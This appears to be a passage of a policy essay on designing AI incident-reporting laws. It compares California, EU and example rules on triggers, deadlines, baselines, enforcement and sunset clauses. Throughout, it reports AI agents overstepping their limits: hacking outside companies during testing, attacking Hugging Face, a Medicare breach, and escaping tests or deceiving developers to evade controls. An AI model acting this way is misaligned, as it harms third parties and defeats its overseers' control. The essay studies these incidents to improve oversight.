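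Australia's experience is not unique. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked for comment.

### What does general law already do?

Existing law has a fairly clear gap on incident reports. Hacking laws usually require intent, so they are little help against a company whose agent acted on its own. Data breach laws often require notice, but mainly when somebody obtains personal information. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agent has escaped and attacked someone.

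General law works better once an incident is public, because an attorney general can't demand records of an incident he doesn't know about. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and later subpoenaed the company.

This information gap doesn't prove that AI companies also need new technical rules. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that recent failures came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented. But Thallam thinks Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting regime.

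Proving a gap in existing law takes time, and whether there is one may stay uncertain until courts decide how older laws apply to AI. A lawsuit in California may provide part of the answer. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a statute that lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices by any business. The groups want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. They call five practices unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

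If the groups win, a court will have used a general business statute to stop work that California's own AI statute allows. If they lose, it may be because private plaintiffs under the business statute must normally have lost money or property, which means a judge could dismiss the case without deciding whether the companies acted unfairly. Such a dismissal would be little evidence of a gap in existing law. A ruling that only the legislature can decide such a question would be much stronger evidence that a new law is necessary.

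Neither outcome would replace a reporting duty. The groups could list AI break-ins and other incidents at the start of their complaint only because companies, officials or journalists had made them public.

### Recording a baseline

The evaluators of the database right had no reliable count of databases from before or after the law, and they were never able to make up for this. For incident reporting, a baseline would be the number of incidents, how long companies took to discover each one, and how long they then took to tell the victim.

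Collecting this information need not delay the law. A legislature could start the duty immediately and give companies three months to search the previous year's records. At least one large company can do this kind of search, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

Companies would bear most of the cost, and the results would be imperfect. A company that kept poor records would appear to have had few incidents. The months just before the law might also look unusually good, because companies were already changing their behaviour. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a new system for tracking and disclosing such cases. The baseline should therefore give monthly figures to show whether notice was already getting faster.

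A comparison group would be harder to find for an AI rule than for a data breach law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research showing that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average. Researchers could compare states because their breach laws differed. But the same few companies develop the most advanced AI models for every state, so a strict law in one state may change their behaviour everywhere.

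### Acting before the evidence exists

Some harms are too serious for a legislature to wait until it can measure them. If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous virus, a well-documented baseline would not help the victims. Compensation might not work either. According to the November complaint, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't pay damages worth more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should.

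Legislators may also learn very little about rare disasters by waiting. Suppose an AI accident would cause $500 billion of damage, and a reporting duty costing $10 million a year would cut the chance of it by a tenth. If the yearly chance of the accident is one in 1,000, the duty prevents $50 million of expected damage a year, well above its cost. If the chance is one in 100,000, the duty prevents only $500,000 a year and isn't worth having. Two years without an accident would hardly help legislators tell which estimate is right, because an accident is very unlikely in that time under either one.

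The Australian review found that even the companies developing the technology don't know the full extent of the risks. This is a reason to act early, since they can't rule out the more pessimistic estimates. But it's also uncertain whether a given precaution will work, so uncertainty about the risks doesn't justify adopting every precaution proposed.

Less serious events can provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't, may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. In one hospital study, less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm. With a duty to report near misses, officials could therefore spot a dangerous pattern before anyone dies.

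The main risk of acting early is that legislators choose the wrong rule and then keep it. This may already be happening with incident reports. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition of a reportable incident almost exactly, even though it seems to miss the incidents that have worried governments most. Once several states share a definition, each has a reason to keep it, because changing it would make the law less uniform.

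Temporary duties are usually easier to undo than permanent rights, because legislators can end them without taking anyone's property. This argument is stronger for a cheap reporting duty than for one that forces companies to rebuild their products. But a safety duty that ends too early leaves the public unprotected. Legislators who need to act quickly therefore do best with a duty that is cheap to start and easy to correct. Where a reporting duty clearly can't prevent an irreversible harm, they may need stricter limits from the beginning, even though a mistake would do more harm.

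### Which incidents count?

The chip statute and the first e-money directive tied their scope to technical details that soon became less relevant. A definition based on harm avoids this problem but can still be too narrow. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or their theft or alteration, if this causes death or injury
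- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Medicare breach injured nobody and caused little damage, so only the deception category could have covered it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply that category to the Hugging Face attack. They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but doubt that an attack with limited damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials would need details of an incident to judge whether it meets the test, but the company has to provide them only if it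 does. Fischer and Presta report that no escape by an AI system has so far clearly qualified under these state laws.

The EU has a similar difficulty with its duty to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Many of these terms are vague. Cybersecurity breaches are also included in the European Commission's guidance, which doesn't bind courts. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

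Guidance can narrow a rule's scope further. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises draft EU guidance for assuming that one system causes one failure. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the November complaint.

Companies have taken advantage of unclear definitions before. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers denied that defects were safety-related when regulators asked for documents. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the same defects. Some state laws exempted encrypted data from breach reporting, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

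In the example, a better trigger would be an event that a company can recognise without predicting a catastrophe. The company would have to report if its AI system entered another organisation's computers without permission, escaped a test environment or disabled safety monitoring, even if this caused no damage. A compute threshold could limit the duty to large developers, but officials should be able to replace it. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

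The main objection to a broad trigger is that it would produce too many reports. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* mentions an account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour. If companies filed 20,000 reports a year and an official spent four hours on each, the regulator would need about 45 full-time staff just to read them. The regulator could instead ask for individual reports only when a system reaches an outside organisation, and for monthly totals of all other incidents.

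### When does the clock start?

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The EU requires a report "without undue delay" for general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

A separate article of the EU AI Act sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The practical guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* lists them as 15 days in general, ten for a death and two for the most severe or widespread cases. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the duty begins once the provider knows of the incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. An incomplete first report is enough to meet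 the deadline.

If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to give notice by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The government would still not have learned of the break-in until 57 days after it happened, because OpenAI took so long to discover it. A deadline that runs from discovery can reward a company for not looking for breaches. The duty should therefore also require companies to search their agents' records regularly, perhaps every month.

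Short deadlines can distract staff who are trying to stop an attack, and early reports are often wrong. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and details later. This would have suited the Medicare case. OpenAI has admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Australian ministers weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing 12 days after the email.

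### Other laws and other countries

Drafters should state whether a new duty replaces older duties or adds to them. California's statute leaves existing liabilities in place, so a company can't use a timely report as a defence against a victim's lawsuit. It also overrides newer local rules on catastrophic AI risk. State officials may let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead, but only if it is at least substantially equivalent to California's.

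Without such arrangements, one incident could require separate reports to three American states, the EU and the victim's own government. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center offers a model for avoiding this. It takes reports of incidents such as chemical spills and rail accidents and passes each to the right agency. A single contact point costs money, and governments must first agree on what a report contains. States may also fear that a common standard would weaken their own.

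The reporting duties in California and the EU also don't require a developer to notify the organisation its AI system attacked. California's ordinary reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and the EU's go to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. Even if both laws had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI could have complied without telling Australia anything. The example duty would also require notice to the victim, through a contact point with staff on call.

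### Who enforces the duty?

New York's law on hiring tools shows that a duty achieves little when the enforcing agency waits for complaints. Under California's statute, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation and apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of equally powerful models must also report incidents, but the statute sets no fine if they don't.

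For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is one ten-thousandth of a year's sales. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $300 million for that company, and it also applies to failures to report, according to Latham & Watkins.

People share less information when they fear punishment such as large fines. American aviation addresses this by having pilots and other staff send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. The regulator generally can't use these reports for enforcement. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. When the railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies took part, so relying on voluntary reporting alone would be risky for AI.

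The example duty could combine both methods. A company would face a large fine for hiding an incident, but not for facts it disclosed when reporting a near miss promptly and honestly. Because victims could object that this protects careless companies, the protection should cover only fines from the regulator that receives the report, and victims should remain free to sue.

### Counting the incidents nobody reports

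From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. This improves on the database right, which produced no official figures. But if the definition of an incident excludes nearly everything, the summary may contain no incidents, and readers will not know whether companies had no safety problems, failed to report them, or did not have to report them.

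Companies should keep a dated record of each incident they decide not to report, with the reason, and inspectors should check a sample. New York's employers could exempt themselves without leaving a record. Keeping these records would take staff time, and they might contain trade secrets or describe unfixed security flaws. Regulators could publish totals and keep the details confidential, as California does with its reports.

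Other people can help find missing reports. California accepts reports from the public and protects employees responsible for managing safety risks who disclose serious dangers or violations. Extra sources have been useful in aviation. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that official systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

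### Sunset clauses and legal experiments

A review clause requires an evaluation but leaves the law in force, whereas a sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) treats the two as related tools. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) distinguish automatic expiry from expiry that depends on a vote. Governments used sunset clauses widely during the COVID-19 pandemic so that restrictions would last no longer than necessary.

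Critics usually object that temporary law discourages investment. If a company spends $6 million on a monitoring system that would last six years, it pays $1 million for each year of use. If the legal duty to monitor expires after three years and the system has no other purpose, the cost rises to $2 million a year. The problem is worse for a property right, because a plant breeder may need ten years to develop a variety and many more to earn back the money. Legislators can reduce the problem by letting existing rights run their full term, as Australia did when it abolished the innovation patent.

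Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, which gives people more certainty in the long run. *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses in Relation to Constitutional Authority* adds that a known timetable promotes certainty. Both arguments are reasonable if legislators keep to the timetable, but weaker if they repeatedly extend a law at the last minute.

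Renewal also gives lobbyists a date to prepare for. Companies that benefit from a rule, or that sell help complying with it, have more reason to attend the hearings than members of the public who gain or lose only a little. The owners of a right may not have to wait for the renewal date. For example, Congress made the boat hull right permanent in 1999, before the study of its effects had begun.

A law can also expire without anyone concluding that it is no longer needed. America's security rules for chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because the Senate didn't pass an extension in time, although the House of Representatives had approved one almost unanimously.

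Experimental legislation tests a temporary rule, often on a limited group. Ranchordás (2021) warns in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that poor design limits what such experiments can prove. AI incident reporting would be especially hard to test by comparing companies, since only about a dozen suppliers have models above the EU's compute threshold. Exempting half of them would produce a tiny sample and leave some victims uninformed. A regulator could instead require a short notice of every incident but choose at random which ones need a full technical report. After two years, it could check whether the incidents with full reports had led to more repairs or useful warnings than the others.

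Whether a rule lapses or continues by default at review should depend on which mistake would do more damage. An exclusive right that nobody can show to be useful should normally lapse for new works, because the public pays for it. A duty that guards against severe harm should normally continue until legislators vote to end it, although a useless duty could then survive through inertia, as the database right did. Conditional sunset clauses offer a compromise. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) classifies them mainly by how much legal certainty they provide. A condition tied to a published figure should be easier to predict than one that depends on a minister's opinion.

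### A reporting duty with numbers

The last column of the table gives one possible design for the example duty. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what would work best.

| | California | EU, most advanced general-purpose models | Example duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Unauthorised access to outside computers, escape from a test, or disabled monitoring |
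| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Without undue delay | 72 hours for a short notice, 30 days for a full report |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Regulator and victim |
| Baseline | None required | None required | Search of the previous 12 months |
| Review | Yearly advice on key definitions | Periodic evaluations | Evaluation and vote in year four |
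| If legislators do nothing | Duty continues | Duty continues | Short notices continue, full reports end |

The share of incidents reported and the time before victims hear of them would be better measures of success than the number of reports. That number could rise because companies were finding more incidents, more people were using agents, or the agents had become more dangerous.

Suppose that in year three companies report 60 incidents that reached outside organisations. Inspectors, victims and whistleblowers independently find 30 such incidents, 24 of which the companies also reported. The estimated share reported is 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent, which suggests about 75 incidents in total. With only 30 cases to check, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 91 per cent. The estimated share will be too high if the incidents that outsiders notice are the ones companies find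 hardest to hide.

The baseline might show that victims' median wait for notice fell from 60 days to 40 in the year before the law took effect. If the wait falls to 20 days by year three, the evaluator can't attribute the whole improvement to the duty, because notice was already getting faster. Companies might have reached 20 days anyway, so the evaluator would need to ask the companies what they changed because of the law and check their answers against their internal records.

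Legislators could set the targets in advance at 75 per cent of incidents reported and a median wait of no more than 30 days. The example would meet both, but the first only narrowly, given the small sample. The evaluator would also have to find out whether anyone used the reports, for instance to repair a flaw or warn other companies. If the full reports had produced no more repairs or warnings than the short notices, legislators should let the full reports end. The 72-hour notice could continue at little cost, and abolishing it would still require a vote.
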